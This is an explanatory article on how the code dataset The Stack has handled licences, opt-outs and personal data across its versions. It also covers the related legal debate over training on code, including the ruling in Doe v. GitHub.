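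They found no licence for 112.5 million repositories, or 82 per cent of the total. (This is slightly more than the number they say they scanned, and they don't explain the difference.) MIT was the most common licence, at 9.6 per cent, followed by Apache 2.0 at 2.7 per cent.

V1 excluded every repository without a detected licence. Some of the owners were probably happy to share their code and had never thought about licences, but the researchers didn't assume so.

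### How the wrong code can pass

Suppose Ana publishes a file under the GPL, and Ben copies it into a project with an MIT licence. Ben has no right to change the licence, but v1 accepted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. Ben's repository is enough to bring Ana's file into the dataset, which would list Ben's project as the source.

The researchers chose this rule because copying also happens in the other direction. If Ana's file has an MIT licence and Ben copies it into a GPL project, Ana's permission still applies, so there is no reason to exclude the file. A program can't tell from the file which project had it first. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged the risk and asked users to report misclassified files.

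Kocetkov and colleagues wrongly counted the MPL, LGPL and EPL, which are weak copyleft licences, among the 18 permissive licences in their first release. On 27 October 2022 they added a notice to their paper saying that someone had pointed out the error. Release 1.1 removed the code under those three licences and extended the list to 193 licences, according to BigCode's *Datasets*. For the new list, they relied on the Blue Oak Council, which classifies permissive licences. They did not repeat their experiments because weak copyleft code made up less than 0.5 per cent of the Python data.

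### What the filter cost

Kocetkov and colleagues also tested whether permissive code alone was enough to train a competitive model. They compared their 350-million-parameter models with two earlier ones of similar size, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. The scores are percentages of problems solved within 100 attempts, on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems:

| Model or training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
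|---|---|---|
| The Stack, permissive only | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| The Stack, any licence | 44.0 | 61.0 |
| Codex (300 million parameters) | 36.3 | Not reported |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 35.2 | 51.8 |

The researchers trained two models on near-deduplicated code from The Stack, one using only permissively licensed code and the other using code under any licence. The first matched earlier models but did worse than the second. After the researchers removed files containing HumanEval problems, the gap on that test grew from 7 to 9.5 percentage points. The unfiltered dataset was much larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of code quality from that of dataset size. The models were also too small to show how much a current model would lose from licence filtering.

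### Unlicensed code since v2

The Stack v2 was the first version to include unlicensed code, but it still excluded code under commercial and copyleft licences. Lozhkov and colleagues left out commercially licensed code because its developers did not intend it for commercial use. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training, and because there was relatively little of it. They gave no reason in the same passage for including unlicensed code. The additional code is an obvious attraction, given how few repositories in v1 had a detected licence.

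Excluding copyleft code out of respect for developers' wishes is hard to defend if unlicensed code is included. A developer who releases code under the GPL gives everyone permission to copy and change it on certain conditions, whereas one who publishes code on GitHub without a licence gives other users little more than the right to view and fork it. However, copyleft advocates had objected publicly to training, while developers who don't add a licence have no organisation to speak for them.

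V3 uses the same approach as v2 and gives each file its own label. ScanCode, a licence-detection program, reads files whose names suggest that they contain licence information, such as LICENSE, COPYING or README. Any licence it finds applies to all files in the same folder and the folders below it. If several licences cover a file, one non-permissive licence is enough to exclude it. Some invented cases show how this works:

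| File | Licence found | Label | Included in v3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a project with an MIT licence | MIT | permissive | Yes |
| In a subfolder of that project with its own GPL licence | MIT and GPL | non_permissive | No |
| In a project with no licence | None | no_license | Yes |
| In a project whose only GPL notice is at the top of its source files | None | no_license | Yes |

The last case follows from which files ScanCode reads. Missing a licence was fairly harmless in v1, which left the repository out, but in v3 it can bring copyleft code into the dataset as unlicensed.

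Hugging Face provides the licence label with each file, so anyone training a model can choose to use only permissive code. This leaves the decision to the dataset's users instead of the developers who wrote the code. Hugging Face also tells users to follow the original licences, including any requirement to give credit, but this gives them no terms to follow for unlicensed code.

### Does training need a licence?

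A licence's conditions matter only if training requires the author's permission. Kocetkov and colleagues summarise both sides of the debate over whether it does. Bradley Kuhn, an advocate of copyleft, argued in 2022 that a model is a derivative work of the code used to train it. If so, a model trained on GPL code would have to carry a copyleft licence. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, made a similar argument about permissive licences.

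On the other side, Rothchild and Rothchild argued in 2022 that training probably qualifies as fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some uses without permission. If so, a company wouldn't need to meet a licence's conditions to train on the code.

Neither argument gives a purely legal reason to use only permissively licensed code. If training is fair use, copyright law allows training on GPL and unlicensed code too. If a model is a derivative work, its makers would have to credit the authors even when the code is MIT-licensed. The filter makes more sense as an attempt to follow developers' wishes, and Kocetkov and colleagues described it as a first step towards giving developers control over their code.

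US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on authors' works was. The authors asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a legal research startup but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Neither case was about code.

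Butterick is also one of the lawyers for a group of programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. The programmers said the tools could reproduce their code without its copyright notices, and that this broke a US law against removing such information. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Miller (2026) explained for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools create new works that never contained the notices, so they don't remove anything from an existing copy.

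Under the ruling, the programmers cannot use this law against the tools' output on the facts they alleged. The ruling leaves open whether training on code infringes copyright, whether the companies broke the same law in handling the code used to train the models, and whether they breached any contracts with the programmers.

Advocates for programmers disagreed about the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued for this outcome. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called it a win for programmers.

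### How developers opt out

BigCode set up an opt-out because some developers would object even to lawful training on their code. Developers can use a lookup tool, "Am I in The Stack?", to check whether the dataset includes their repositories. To have any removed, they open an issue in BigCode's opt-out repository on GitHub and list them. BigCode checks that the developer owns them and leaves them out of the next release. It also keeps a record of the request so that the code doesn't return in later versions.

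The opt-out process was more private and less flexible at first. Developers filled in a form, received an invitation to a private repository and made their request there. BigCode could remove either all of a user's public repositories or none. It later let developers choose individual repositories, commits or issues to remove.

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months. Release 1.1 applied opt-out requests made by 15 November 2022, and release 1.2 applied those made by 9 February 2023. BigCode lists no later v1 release, so a developer who asked to opt out in March 2023 had to wait for v2 in 2024.

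Removing code from a new release doesn't remove it from older copies, so BigCode added a rule to v1's terms of use that anyone who downloaded the dataset had to move to the latest usable version whenever BigCode changed it. Downloaders had to agree to this and share their email address. Anyone who passed the dataset on had to impose the same terms. BigCode also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its existing form if it could no longer maintain it.

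V3 still has the lookup tool and the opt-out, and Hugging Face removes repositories before each patch release. Neither the documentation for the training set nor Hugging Face's page for the full corpus mentions a duty to update old copies. Both describe the dataset's own licence as ODC-By, which lets people share a database as long as they give credit.

### Objections to the opt-out

Critics of the opt-out say that consent should come before collection. An opt-out works only for people who have heard of the dataset, so developers who haven't opted out may not mind being included or may not know that they are. This was less of a problem in v1, where every developer had at least published code under a licence. V3 also includes beginners' projects with no licence and no stars, whose owners are probably among the least likely to follow news about training data.

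A common reply is that people who choose a permissive licence have already agreed to reuse. Contributors to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, debated this in July 2026 in a forum thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. One objected to having their contributions in the dataset, and another answered that the MIT licence lets anyone use the software "without restriction" and that people who want to limit its use should say so when they choose a licence.

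The first contributor replied that the MIT licence does require copies to include the copyright notice, and argued that the dataset separates files from their notices and that training loses the notices altogether. Someone else pointed out that v3 detects licences itself. This answers only part of the complaint, because a label such as "MIT" does not include the author's name or the text of the notice. Each v3 entry gives the repository and commit, so a user can find the notice on GitHub if the repository is still there.

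The notice may not be in the training set. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues kept plain-text files only if they had certain names, such as "readme" or "requirements", a rule that would have removed most files called LICENSE. V3 uses the same filters with small adjustments, so it probably leaves out many LICENSE files too.

Another participant said that the US Supreme Court had already ruled that training was fair use. No one in the thread cited a source. A later post quotes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a trial court, not the Supreme Court, called training on copyrighted works "quintessentially transformative".

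The objector also couldn't opt out, because BigCode accepts requests only from a repository's owner, and the repositories belong to the NixOS organisation. The option to remove individual commits is little help with v3, which contains files but no commit history. In 2022 BigCode said it might let people remove code they had contributed to other people's repositories, using GH Archive's push events to check who had contributed. But a push event identifies the account that uploaded the changes, which is not always the person who wrote them.

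Removing a whole project for one contributor would also override the others. A participant who referred the matter to the NixOS Steering Committee was glad to have their own contributions used, because this could make models better at Nix, the project's configuration language. When contributors disagree, a dataset can't respect everyone's wishes unless it can separate their contributions within a file.

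Forks cause a similar problem. The v3 crawl included forks with at least five stars. The original project's owner does not own these forks, so if that owner opts out, a fork with much of the same code can apparently stay in the dataset.

Another complaint, from 2024, was that nearly all the opt-out requests were still open on GitHub. This does not prove that BigCode ignored them, because BigCode removes code when it prepares a new release and can do so without closing the issue. But developers can't tell from an open issue whether their code has been removed, so they have to check the lookup tool again after the next release.

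BigCode could email people who had downloaded v1 of The Stack, but it could not delete opted-out code from their copies or from models already trained on it. One person in the NixOS thread saw little point in opting out because companies had probably trained on the dataset already. The objector replied that opting out had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. An opt-out also applies only to The Stack, and the repository's name stays in GH Archive, so another crawler can still find the project and download it.

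Old copies matter more when they contain personal information. For v3's training set, Hugging Face ran a program that replaces names, email addresses, passwords and keys with placeholders, although it misses some. The full corpus contains the original text. Developers can change a password they published, but they can't remove their email address from copies on other people's computers.

BigCode's main defence is that an open dataset can at least be checked. OpenAI trained Codex on Python files from 54 million public repositories but did not publish the data or say which licences the code had. Developers had no tool like "Am I in The Stack?" and could not have found a mistake like the one with weak copyleft licences. But publishing a dataset also lets people download copies, and a later opt-out doesn't remove code from those.
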